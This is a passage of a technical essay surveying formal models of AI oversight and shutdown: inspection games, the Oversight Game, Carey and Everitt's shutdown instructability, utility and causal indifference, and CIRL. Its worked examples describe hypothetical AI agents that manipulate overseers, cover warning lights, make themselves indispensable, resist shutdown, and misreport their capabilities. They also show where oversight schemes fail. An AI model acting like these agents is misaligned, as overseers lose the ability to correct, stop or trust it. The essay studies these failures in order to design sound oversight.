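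### Committing to an inspection rate

The overseer can do better by committing to an inspection rate and showing it to the agent before the agent chooses. At a rate of 21%, violating earns the agent 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, so it complies. The overseer then inspects 21% of tasks and faces no violations, so it loses 0.21 per task instead of 1. Raising the penalty also helps in this case. If the agent loses 18 when caught, a rate just above 10% is enough.

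This game is easier to solve because the agent sees the rate. In the graph, this blocks the path from the overseer's rule to the agent's utility, so the agent's best policy no longer depends on how the overseer chose the rate. The relevance graph has an arrow only from the agent's rule to the overseer's, so we can first solve for the agent's response to each rate and then choose the best rate.

Working through the subgames also excludes empty threats. Suppose the agent's policy is to violate unless the overseer inspects every task. The overseer's best reply is to inspect every task, losing 1 each time, and the agent then complies. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on the agent being prepared to violate even if the overseer inspects, say, 50% of tasks, when doing so would lose the agent 3 on average. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes this threat because it requires the players'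 policies to be in equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach.

The commitment has to bind the overseer for the same reason. Once the agent complies, each inspection looks like a waste of money, so an overseer who is free to skip inspections will want to. It also matters that the agent sees only the inspection rate. If it knew which tasks would be inspected, it would violate on all the others, and the overseer's best policy would be to inspect every task.

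### More than one equilibrium

The original oversight game has only one equilibrium, but many games have several, which can lead to very different predictions. Hammond and colleagues describe a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and an employer who can see only whether the worker went to university. In one set of equilibria the worker never goes, in another the worker always goes, and in a third only some hard workers go. The worker's expected utility is 5, 3.5 and 4 respectively. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) finds eight equilibria in a small MAID in which one side tries to deter another from attacking.

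Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a question about a game with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. If someone secretly forces the worker to go to university, for example, the worker's expected utility could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. (The paper lists only the endpoints, but the employer's policy in the first set of equilibria allows every value in between.) For a safety claim, it matters whether the claim holds in every equilibrium. Narrower solution concepts such as subgame perfection leave fewer equilibria to check, but they assume more about how rational the players are.

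### Players who forget

An equilibrium in which each player randomises separately at each decision always exists if the players remember everything they have seen and done. It also always exists under the weaker condition that the relevance graph for each player's own decisions has no cycles. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses variations on a coin-matching game to show that such an equilibrium may not exist without this weaker condition.

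One of their games translates easily into oversight. Suppose an agent hides a forbidden file on server A or server B. The overseer's two inspectors can't talk to each other, and they find the file only if both search the right server. If the agent is equally likely to use either server, the overseer does best by sending both inspectors to the same one. But if they always search A, the agent will use B, and vice versa. If each inspector tosses a coin, they search the same server only half the time, so the overseer would do better with a fixed plan, and this isn't stable either. An equilibrium exists only if the inspectors can share a single coin toss beforehand, in which case they find the file half the time.

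In this case the inspectors don't know each other's choices. Fox and colleagues call it forgetfulness when a single player doesn't know their own earlier choices. An absent-minded player can't even tell whether they have already made a decision. Their example is a driver who wants to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether the first has gone by. The first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Any fixed plan earns at most 1, because the driver has to do the same thing at both exits. Taking each exit with probability 1/3 earns 4/3 on average.

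*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that designers usually know exactly what an AI agent will forget, which makes imperfect-recall models more useful for AI systems than for people. However, solving a two-player zero-sum game becomes NP-hard as soon as one player has imperfect recall.

### Recent models of human oversight

Causal games have sometimes been used to model oversight. In their tutorial, Carey and colleagues draw one for a scheme in which a helper system criticises a learning system's work for a human judge. They ask what the learner would do if someone changed the helper so that it always approved. A learner that doesn't know about the change carries on as before, but one that does can adapt and exploit it. They also worry that the two systems might collude to manipulate the human.

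*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example of an AI system that misunderstands its own evaluation. A human is testing whether the system reports its capabilities honestly, and can already see what they are. The system believes that the human can't see them and is looking for dangerous capabilities, so it always reports low capabilities. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. Its capabilities are high 10% of the time, and in those cases the human catches the lie and refuses to deploy the system. It therefore earns 0.8 on average, instead of the 1 it would get by being honest.

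This outcome isn't an equilibrium of the real game or of the imagined one. Ordinary MAIDs can't represent it because in them every player knows which game they are playing. Foxabbott and colleagues add to the model each player's beliefs about the game and about the other players' beliefs. Nash equilibria still exist in these larger models, but often require behaviour that a rational player wouldn't expect from the others. Foxabbott and colleagues propose cutting off the chain of beliefs at some depth, finding the best response at the bottom, and working back up.

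In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human doesn't lose. The proof assumes a Markov potential game, in which, whenever one player alone changes policy, a single shared function changes by exactly as much as that player's value. The human's value is this function plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy. A further assumption about the burden of asking keeps this term from outweighing the gain in the shared function.

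Potential games of this kind always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The inspection game has none, so it isn't a potential game and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Overman and Bayati treat their assumptions as a specification that designers should meet by choosing the costs and penalties. But even players with identical interests can end up in a bad equilibrium. Suppose both lose 10 if the agent takes an unsafe action, which is prevented only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both also lose 1 if the agent asks and 1 if the human oversees. If the agent asks and the human oversees, both lose 2. If the agent acts without asking and the human trusts it, both lose 10, but this is also an equilibrium because neither can prevent the action by switching alone.

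In the paper's experiments, which didn't include a human overseer, the two players learned to cooperate. In a grid world with lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the simulated human learned to oversee there. This eliminated violations even though the simulated human only picked safe moves at random. In a more realistic test, two 30-billion-parameter language models learned the two roles, and safety violations fell on tasks that used software tools.

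*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives each side private information. The human knows their own preferences, and the agent knows something about the environment that the human doesn't. The agent has to ask to find out whether the human wanted to oversee, so an agent that rarely asks learns little about what the human wants.

### What a rational overseer leaves out

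In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the overseer must inspect exactly 20% of tasks. But when the agent violates 25% of the time, the overseer loses 1 per task at any inspection rate, so they have no reason of their own to choose 20%. If they inspect 15% of tasks, the agent's best response is to violate every time, and the overseer loses 0.15 + 0.85 × 4 = 3.55 per task. If they inspect 25% of tasks, the agent's best response is never to violate.

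Hammond and colleagues allow for players who are less than fully rational, such as those who settle for a nearly optimal policy. This makes the predictions much vaguer. Suppose the overseer inspects 20% of the time and changes policy only if they would gain more than 0.5 per task. Any violation rate from 0 to about 41% is then stable.

Treating the overseer as rational can also hide the robot's incentive to manipulate them. Earlier, the robot gained by sending a reassuring report that cut the chance of a shutdown from 0.2 to 0.02. If a rational overseer knew that the robot would send this report whatever the truth, they would learn nothing from it and would press the switch as often as before. Sending the report would then earn the robot 7.5, less than it would earn without the report, so it wouldn't send it. In this case, a chance node that describes how people actually react shows the incentive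 to manipulate better than a decision node for an ideally rational overseer.

Rational players can't develop unwarranted trust either, because in equilibrium each player has correct expectations about the other's policy. Yet Overman and Bayati list unwarranted trust among the ways people could lose control of AI systems without any hostile intent, along with decisions that become too numerous or complex to oversee.

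A designer who doesn't know how a real overseer will behave can model the overseer both as a fixed reaction and as a rational player, and look for designs that work in either case. Committing to a visible inspection rate comes close, because its success depends on the agent's payoffs and on someone carrying out the inspections, but not on the overseer's day-to-day judgement. The main risk is that the overseer lets the rate fall below 20% after months without finding a violation. Having a machine choose which tasks to inspect would help, provided that the agent can't influence the machine.

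## Specifying safe shutdown: obedience, vigilance and caution

An overseer who catches an agent doing harm needs to be able to stop it. The robots in the earlier examples could prevent this in several ways. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt give three conditions under which the human can expect no harm overall. The conditions concern what the agent does and how the human responds, so they apply whatever objective produced the agent's behaviour.

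### The shutdown problem

A shutdown problem is a SCIM in which one agent makes two decisions and a causal path runs through five nodes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is what the agent does before the human gives an instruction.
- H is the human's instruction, and H = 0 asks the agent to shut down.
- D₂ is what the agent does next, such as stopping or carrying on.
- S is 0 if the agent and any subagents have shut down.
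- U is the human's utility. In earlier diagrams U stood for the agent's reward, which need not appear here at all.

The model can contain other nodes and arrows. A policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0, where 0 is the level of utility that counts as neutral.

The instruction, the choice to obey and the shutdown have separate nodes because each can happen without the others. An agent can receive an instruction and ignore it. It can also choose to stop but fail, for example because at D₁ it built a helper that has no off switch and is still working. An overseer who pulls the plug can shut the agent down whatever it chooses at D₂. To represent this, the model needs an arrow from H to S.

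H is a chance node, so the human can follow any rule, including a careless one. Although the model has only one instruction, Carey and Everitt argue that it also covers longer interactions, because at any step we can treat the agent's current decision as D₂ and everything it did earlier as D₁.

Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Carey's thesis gives the equations. A variable L is 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if not, with equal probability. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. If it doesn't, the user's instruction matches what they want (H = L), and if it does, the instruction is the opposite (H = 1 − L). The chatbot then stops or carries on. Carrying on gives the user a utility of 1 if they value the conversation and −1 if they don't, and stopping gives 0.

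A chatbot that respects and obeys the user continues the conversation with the half of users who value it and stops for the rest. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/2, so the policy is beneficial.

### Three conditions

An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

An obedient agent is certain to shut down if we intervene to set the instruction to "shut down". The intervention matters because some agents, like the robot that persuaded its overseer, never receive this instruction. They therefore meet the weaker condition P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which covers only instructions the human actually gives, but they may not be obedient.

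The human is vigilant if

E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] implies H = 0

where pa^H is what the human knows when giving the instruction, and U_{S=0} is the utility they would get if the agent shut down. In other words, the human asks for shutdown whenever they can expect to do worse under the agent's policy than they would if it stopped. The expectations use the true probabilities and the agent's real policy, so someone can fail to be vigilant while sincerely believing that all is well. Vigilant people may also ask for shutdown more often than necessary. A person who knows nothing about the agent can be vigilant by always telling it to stop, and better information lets them do so less often. An agent ensures vigilance if the human is vigilant with probability 1 under its policy.

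An agent is cautious if

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

so that shutting it down, after whatever it has already done, doesn't leave the human with negative expected utility.

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. To see why all three are necessary, suppose a robot works in a building. Its work is worth 10 to the owner on a normal day and −50 on the fifth of days when it has a fault. A warning light shows the fault, and the owner then tells the robot to stop, which gives a utility of 0.

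| What the robot does | Obedient? | Owner vigilant? | Owner's utility if the robot shuts down | Owner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the light alone and stops when told | yes | yes | 0 | 8 |
| ignores the instruction | no | yes | 0 | −2 |
| covers the warning light | yes | no | 0 | −2 |
| makes the building's flood pumps depend on it | yes | yes | −60 | −2 |

The robot that covers the light would stop if told to, but the owner no longer knows when to stop it. With the light covered, letting the robot work is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average, so a vigilant owner would stop it every day.

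The robot that controls the pumps has made itself indispensable, because if it shuts down, the building floods and the owner loses 60. On a faulty day the owner sees the light and still lets the robot work, because losing 50 is better than losing 60. The owner is vigilant and the robot is obedient, but the owner still loses 2 a day on average, so the policy fails the caution condition.

### Why the human comes out ahead

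Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. They compare the policy with a forced shutdown in each situation the human might be in when giving the instruction, as described by what the human knows. If the human can expect to do worse than they would with a shutdown, vigilance means that they ask for one and obedience means that they get it, so their utility is exactly what a shutdown gives. In every other situation, they can expect to do at least as well as with a shutdown. What the human knows comes before the shutdown, so forcing a shutdown wouldn't change how likely each situation is. Averaging over the situations therefore gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. Caution makes the right side at least 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

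The proof uses only instructions that the human actually gives, so the weaker form of obedience is enough. Carey and Everitt call a policy weakly shutdown instructable if it is obedient in this weaker sense, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

The guarantee covers safety but not usefulness, because a robot that shuts itself down every morning before doing anything is shutdown instructable and earns the owner 0.

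*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the three conditions for a more general game and shows that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. The robot example suggests why, since a robot that obeys and never interferes with its owner can still do harm if the owner doesn't look at the light. The restated version of caution considers only the value of an immediate shutdown at the outset, so it would not rule out a robot that took over the pumps later.

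### Agents that stop without being told

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which isn't always practical. The alternative is an agent that works out for itself when to stop. A policy is shutdown aligned if, for every pa^H that can occur,

E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] implies P(S = 0 | pa^H) = 1

Shutdown alignment uses the same inequality as vigilance, but when the inequality holds, the agent has to shut down, whatever the human says. If the agent is certain to shut down, the two sides are equal, so the inequality can never hold for a shutdown aligned policy. Given what they know, the human therefore never expects to do worse than they would with a shutdown. A cautious, shutdown aligned policy is beneficial by the same proof as before, and every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned.

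Some shutdown aligned policies are disturbing, though. Suppose the chatbot manipulates every user into asking for the opposite of what benefits them, and then disobeys. It carries on when users who value the conversation ask it to stop, and it stops when users who don't value it ask it to carry on. Users get an average utility of 1/2, the same as they would from a chatbot that respects and obeys them. The manipulative chatbot is as disobedient as possible, but it is shutdown aligned because it stops for every user who would be better off without it. By the formal definition it even ensures vigilance, since no user ever does worse than they would with a shutdown.

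This policy depends on the chatbot knowing exactly how its manipulation works. Suppose the manipulation reversed the instruction only 90% of the time. A user who asked the chatbot to stop would then have a 10% chance of meaning it. If the chatbot carried on, it would keep some users in a conversation they didn't want, so the policy would no longer be shutdown aligned. To be shutdown aligned, the chatbot would have to stop every time if it manipulates users, or stop whenever they ask if it doesn't.

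Carey and Everitt generalise this. They prove that a shutdown aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable if it meets four conditions.

- The agent doesn't always shut down.
- Its second decision determines whether it shuts down.
- It is cautious.
- It is uncertain about what the human wants. Whenever the human asks for shutdown or isn't vigilant, the agent can't rule out that a shutdown would be better for them.

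The last condition is the most demanding. It can hold early on, when an agent knows little about its user, but fail as the agent learns more.

### When the human changes their mind

One way to check whether people control an agent is to ask what would happen if they wanted something else. Alexander Turner called passing this test non-obstruction and suggested it as a reason to want corrigible systems. Michael Dennis then conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to get it. *Human Control* formalizes both ideas in a theorem.

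The formal definition uses a set of possible changes to the human. Each change replaces the human's utility function with another and, if necessary, changes how they give instructions. The agent's policy stays the same, as in the post-policy interventions of the last section. The policy is non-obstructive if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] after every change in the set, so the human never does worse on average than they would with a shutdown.

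No agent could pass this test if the changes included the human no longer paying attention. Carey and Everitt therefore limit the theorem to changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human stays vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. The theorem states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all such changes.

To prove that obedience and vigilance are enough, we have to check that both still hold after the change. Vigilance does by assumption. Obedience does because it concerns what happens when we set the instruction ourselves, which overrides any change in how the human gives instructions. A new utility function can't affect whether shutdown happens either, because utility comes after it. The argument of the previous proof then shows that the human does at least as well as with a shutdown.

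In the other direction, we look for a human whom a defective policy would harm. If the agent would disobey in some situation, we can imagine a human who asks for shutdown in that situation and suffers a huge loss if the agent carries on. If vigilance sometimes fails, we can imagine that the human suffers a huge loss whenever the agent carries on in a situation that called for a shutdown request. A large enough loss always makes the policy worse than a shutdown.

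The manipulative chatbot shows why it isn't enough for a policy to be shutdown aligned. Suppose that users no longer care about the conversation and just want the chatbot to obey them, so their utility is 1 if it does what they ask and −1 if it doesn't. (The paper doesn't spell out this function, but these values reproduce its results.) The manipulative chatbot always does the opposite of what users ask, so it earns −1. Shutting it down would satisfy only the half of users who asked it to stop, for an average of 0. This is better than −1, so the chatbot is obstructive. A chatbot that respects and obeys its users would earn 1.

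The theorem also explains why obedience has to cover instructions that the human would never normally give. Obeying only the instructions they would normally give is enough to benefit the human as they are now, but not if they change their mind and ask for something new.

Caution isn't part of the theorem. The robot that controls the flood pumps is non-obstructive towards its owner as they are now, because a loss of 2 is better than a loss of 60, and it stays non-obstructive after any change to the owner that preserves vigilance. The owner can stop the robot at any time, but stopping it causes a large loss.

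Obedience can leave the human worse off if the agent knows more than they do. Suppose the warning light also comes on by mistake on 10% of days, and only the robot can tell when. An obedient robot then works on 70% of days and earns its owner 7, while one that ignored the false alarms would earn 8. In a review of earlier work, Overman and Bayati describe a similar result by Garber and colleagues, who found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. But if the owner wants the robot to stop for some other reason, such as a visitor who is afraid of it, a robot that acts on its own knowledge of the fault will keep working. Obedience is worth the loss of 1 a day to an owner who thinks this might happen often enough, or who doubts that the robot is right about the light.

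### The four criteria of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues listed four things that a corrigible agent must do, at the least.

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

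Obedience covers much of this list. An obedient agent has to make sure that the instruction leads to a shutdown, so it has to repair any broken link between the instruction and the shutdown, and it can't build helpers that would keep running after it shuts down. However, the human in a shutdown problem can only ask for a shutdown, so an agent could be obedient and still resist programmers who tried to alter it while it was running. Carey and Everitt reply that an agent that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

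*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition of safe shutdown, which lets an agent resist for a while, or influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. The paper points out that shutdown instructability rules this out.

Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. An agent that gained too much from having its button pressed might do something harmful to alarm its programmers. Shutdown instructability doesn't require this, because a vigilant human can ask for shutdown as often as they like. Caution limits the danger, since any harm the agent does to provoke a shutdown counts towards U_{S=0}. Thorstad also drops the requirement, because he doesn't assume it would be bad for an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

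Thorstad requires agents to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may depend on the circumstances. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience has no exceptions. They agree that abruptly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, but they address this by defining shutdown so that, ideally, the system stops influencing the world and responsibly hands control back to people. This keeps the guarantee simple, but designers have to work out what a responsible handover involves before they can say whether an agent is obedient.

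### Manipulation that the definition permits

Shutdown instructability protects least against manipulation. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an instructable agent can still influence a person's moods, preferences and instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to leave the person better off on balance. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. An agent could even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

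They also write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This claim is too strong. Suppose a faulty day costs the owner 30 instead of 50, and the robot covers the warning light. Letting it work is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. An owner who can't see the light is right to let the robot work every day, so they are vigilant. The robot would stop if told to, and stopping it costs nothing, so it is shutdown instructable. But the owner gets 2 a day on average instead of the 8 they would get if they could see the light. The robot avoids shutdown on every faulty day by withholding information. The definition guarantees that the human does at least as well as they would with a shutdown, which can be much worse than they would do if well informed.

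Caution has a similar gap because it depends on an average. Suppose that on nine days out of ten, the robot's owner would gain 10 even if it shut down, because of work it has already finished. On the other day, they would lose 90 if it shut down. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, so the robot is cautious even though shutting it down would badly harm the owner one day in ten.

A deeper difference is that Soares and colleagues care about what the agent is trying to do. They reject adding penalties for manipulation to an agent's objective, because the agent would still have a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the penalties didn't cover. They think it would be a mistake to build such an agent even if its search always failed. The agent could still be shutdown instructable for as long as its search kept failing.

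Carey and Everitt chose a behavioural definition partly because it is easier to test, since testers don't need access to the agent's internals or to assume that it maximises utility. Instructability depends on both the agent and the particular human. If the robot's owner goes on holiday and leaves it with a neighbour who doesn't know what the light means, the robot may stop being instructable even though it hasn't changed.

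### Does the definition presuppose the human's values?

Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility. If designers could write U down, they could train an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents because designers are likely to make mistakes about U, so a method that depends on getting U right seems to defeat the purpose. Carey and Everitt accept this objection and agree that their algorithm for imposing the three conditions directly would, as it stands, require access to U.

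The objection is less damaging to the definition as a standard for other methods. Obedience doesn't refer to U. To be vigilant, the owner has to recognise when it would be better for the robot to stop, which they can do by looking at the light, without writing down a utility function. Carey and Everitt suggest that people could get help making these judgements from AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, agents trained to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lying by examining a system's internals. Caution is also easier to aim for than to measure. An agent whose effects are small and reversible is usually safe to stop, and researchers have developed training penalties that encourage such effects without requiring a precise account of what people value.

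Verifying that the conditions hold is still difficult. Testers can check obedience by telling the agent to stop in many different situations. To check vigilance, they also have to know which situations called for a shutdown, which requires an independent way to judge what is good for the human.

Vigilance also has to hold with probability 1, which no real overseer can manage. Suppose the owner in the original example misses the light on one faulty day in a hundred. The owner then loses an average of 0.2 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.1 a day and still gets 7.9. But if a fault could cause a loss of 10,000, the same lapses would lose the owner an average of 20 a day, leaving −12. Approximate vigilance is therefore enough only if there is a limit to the harm an agent can do before someone stops it.

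It would help if the agent had an incentive to tell its overseer everything the overseer needs to know, but Carey writes in his thesis that there is still no theory of how to create that incentive, or of how to ensure vigilance more generally.

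## Objectives that remove the agent's stake in the shutdown instruction

The robot persuaded its overseer never to ask for a shutdown because it earned 10 on a working day and nothing on a day when it stopped. Designers could try to write an objective that gives the robot the same score whether or not it is told to shut down. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt test three earlier designs and one of their own for shutdown instructability, which requires obedience, ensured vigilance and caution. The three earlier designs meet these requirements only under strong assumptions.

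### Choosing a payoff for shutdown

The simplest change is to give the robot a fixed reward c whenever it stops on request. If it leaves the overseer alone, it then gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2c = 8 + 0.2c on average. It gets 9 if it persuades the overseer, so it does so whenever c is below 5.

If c is too high, the robot gains by getting itself shut down. Suppose it can alarm the overseer into asking for a shutdown every day, which also reduces its reward by 1. This earns c − 1, which is more than 8 + 0.2c when c is above 11.25. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an agent will take any action that gives up some task reward to make a press less likely if the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and any action that gives up some to make a press more likely if the payoff is high enough.

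As the robot loses less by influencing the overseer, the safe range for c shrinks towards 10, the robot's payoff from working. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest making the payoff for shutdown equal to the utility the robot could get without a shutdown. A fixed payoff can still fail, because the robot's earlier choices may change the value of its work. A robot that has prepared for a job worth 30 would again gain by avoiding a shutdown with a payoff of 10.

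### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent system could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to the detonation, so it would have no reason to do this.

The version that Carey and Everitt analyse uses two utility functions. R^N rewards the agent's normal task and R^S rewards shutting down. For the robot, R^S is −20 if it or any helper is still running and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses rules π₁ and π₂ for its two decisions to maximise

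E[H·R^N + (1 − H)·(R^S + f(π₁))]

f(π₁) = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0]

The term f is the compensation for a shutdown instruction. To calculate it, we assume that the agent's second rule is the one that maximises E[H·R^N + (1 − H)·R^S]. (The paper prints R^N instead of R^S in the last term of the objective, but the compensation works only with R^S.)

When the instruction comes, the compensation cancels the expected value of R^S and replaces it with the value the agent would have expected without an instruction. At its first decision, the agent therefore maximises E[R^N | H = 1], as if no shutdown could happen. In the persuasion example, leaving the overseer alone now scores 10 and persuading them scores 9, so the robot leaves them alone.

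By the second decision, the compensation is fixed. If the overseer has asked for a shutdown, stopping scores 0 and continuing scores −20, so the robot stops. The task reward no longer counts after a shutdown request, so even a small penalty would be enough if the instruction is clear, but the size of the penalty matters if it is unclear. With a penalty of 20, the robot stops only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the overseer asked it to.

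Carey and Everitt prove that, with a large enough penalty, utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy under four conditions.

- Every first step that is best for the task, given that no shutdown instruction comes, leaves the human vigilant.
- After any such first step, the agent can still obey.
- Both instructions have a positive probability whatever the agent does.
- Every policy is cautious.

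The first two conditions matter most, because they assume that pursuing the task won't mislead the human or create something that nobody can stop. The third fails if a persuaded overseer never asks for a shutdown, but it would hold if the overseer still asked one day in a thousand, even though the robot's scores would be the same in both cases.

Because the score depends on what happens given that no shutdown instruction comes, the agent can still gain by influencing when one comes. Suppose the robot's work is worth 10 on half of days and 4 on the rest, and the overseer's shutdown requests are unrelated to the kind of day. The robot's score is then 7. If it gives up 1 to make the overseer request a shutdown on exactly the poor days, the days without a request are worth 9 and the compensation gives it 9 on the other days too, so it scores higher by arranging its own shutdowns.

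### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor proposed a variant in 2016 that avoids this problem. The agent maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)]

We set the instruction to each value from outside and add the two results. The score leaves out any effect of the agent's first decision on the instruction, so this method is a special case of ignoring a chosen causal path. Arranging shutdowns on poor days now scores 7 − 1 = 6 instead of 7, because the intervention do(H = 1) doesn't change which days are poor.

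The table compares the two methods in four situations. In each one, the robot scores 10 under both methods if it does nothing unusual.

| What the robot could do | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| persuade the overseer, which lowers its task pay by 1 | 9 | 9 |
| leave the off switch out of a helper it builds, which raises its task pay by 1 | 11 | −9 |
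| persuade the overseer, which raises its task pay by 1 | 11 | 11 |
| repair the overseer's warning light, which lowers its task pay by 1 | 9 | 9 |

The methods give different results for the helper. A helper with no off switch keeps running after a shutdown instruction, so R^S is −20. Under utility indifference, the compensation then rises to 11 + 20 = 31, which makes up for the whole loss, so the robot has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong article with the same title as Armstrong's, reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that a similar formula, which subtracts the shutdown utility, is flawed. The article warns designers to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

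Causal indifference does not use compensation. Without an off switch, the robot would score 11 for the task and −20 for the failed shutdown, a total of −9, so it installs the switch. It would do so even if the overseer rarely asked for a shutdown, because the score gives the shutdown case the same weight however rare it is.

Carey and Everitt's conditions for causal indifference are correspondingly weaker. They require that some obedient policy exists, but not that the agent can obey after every first step that suits its task. For all large enough penalties, the optimal policies must also ensure vigilance and be cautious. The agent is then fully shutdown instructable, because do(H = 0) covers instructions that the human would never normally give.

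### When influencing the overseer pays in other ways

Both methods still depend on a vigilant overseer, and the third row of the table shows how that vigilance can fail. Suppose an overseer who trusts the robot also gives it better-paid jobs, so persuasion raises the robot's task pay by 1. Under either method, the robot now chooses persuasion, because it scores 11 rather than 10. The robot would still stop if asked, but the overseer never asks. If this happened in the building example, where the owner needs to stop the robot on faulty days, the owner would get −2 a day on average instead of 8.

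Example 25 in *Human Control* has the same structure. An AI system decides whether to manipulate its operator and then whether to shut down. Half of operators want it to shut down, and without manipulation, operators ask for what they want. Manipulation stops half of those who want a shutdown from asking for one, and it raises the system's normal reward by γ. Both indifference methods choose manipulation for any positive γ. The system then keeps running against the wishes of a quarter of all operators, and each of them loses 4.

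Carey and Everitt give the operator's expected utility as −1/4, which is worse than the 0 from a shutdown. The equations printed with the example don't match its description, but the figure is correct if the operators who want the system to continue gain 1.5 each, since 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. The system gains nothing from the change in the instruction, so it has no control incentive on the instruction. But every optimal policy changes the instruction as a side effect, so the system has an impact incentive on it.

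The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The warning light has failed, and the robot could repair it so that the owner knows when to stop it. The repair lowers the robot's score from 10 to 9, so it leaves the light broken. Even if the repair didn't lower its score, the robot would have no reason to make it, because the repair only improves the owner's instructions, and changes in the instructions don't affect the score. An objective that makes the agent indifferent to deceiving the overseer also makes it indifferent to informing them. This conflicts with Soares and colleagues' requirement that a corrigible agent tend to repair safety measures or report that they have broken.

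### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives the agent a stake in good instructions. The human's preferences L are hidden from the agent, which tries to maximise the human's own utility:

max_π E[U]

The agent learns about L from what the human does, including any request to shut down. In the building example, a CIRL robot that can't detect its own faults would repair the light, because the owner is better off when the light works, but it wouldn't persuade the owner to stop asking for shutdowns, because that would leave the owner worse off.

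Carey and Everitt prove that, under four conditions, CIRL is shutdown aligned, meaning that the agent stops whenever the human would expect to do better with a shutdown.

- The agent's observations tell it exactly what the human prefers.
- The agent's second decision determines whether it shuts down.
- The human never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better.
- The agent knows everything the human knows when giving the instruction, apart from what it learns about L.

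Shutdown alignment isn't enough for control, as the manipulative chatbot example showed. The theorem that derives weak shutdown instructability from shutdown alignment assumes the agent is still uncertain about what the human wants, but CIRL's result assumes the agent has found out, so few agents are likely to meet both requirements.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a CIRL agent has an incentive to follow a human who gives optimal instructions. Later work found that it may ignore a less rational human, or any human if its initial beliefs are inaccurate. Suppose the owner asks the robot to stop on every faulty day and, by mistake, on a tenth of normal days. A fifth of days are faulty, but the designers gave the robot the belief that only one in a hundred is. The robot therefore calculates a 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 chance of a stop request on a normal day and a 0.01 chance of one on a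 faulty day. When the owner asks it to stop, it continues because the expected gain, 0.099 × 10, is more than the expected loss, 0.01 × 50. The owner gets an average of −2 a day, when obedience would have given 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. The instruction can't correct the designers' mistake, because the robot uses the mistaken belief to interpret it.

Soares and colleagues raise a related objection to relying on an agent's uncertainty about its utility function. They imagine an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because their mistake lies in how they told it to work out what is good.

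### Two models of the same operator

Example 26 shows what can happen when a CIRL agent is wrong about how a person reacts to manipulation. An operator is equally likely to prefer option 0 (shutdown), 1 or 2, and reports this preference to the agent, which then chooses an option. Apart from a bonus for manipulation, the operator gets 0 if the agent shuts down. Otherwise, the operator gets 1 if the agent carries out the preferred option and −1 if it carries out a different one.

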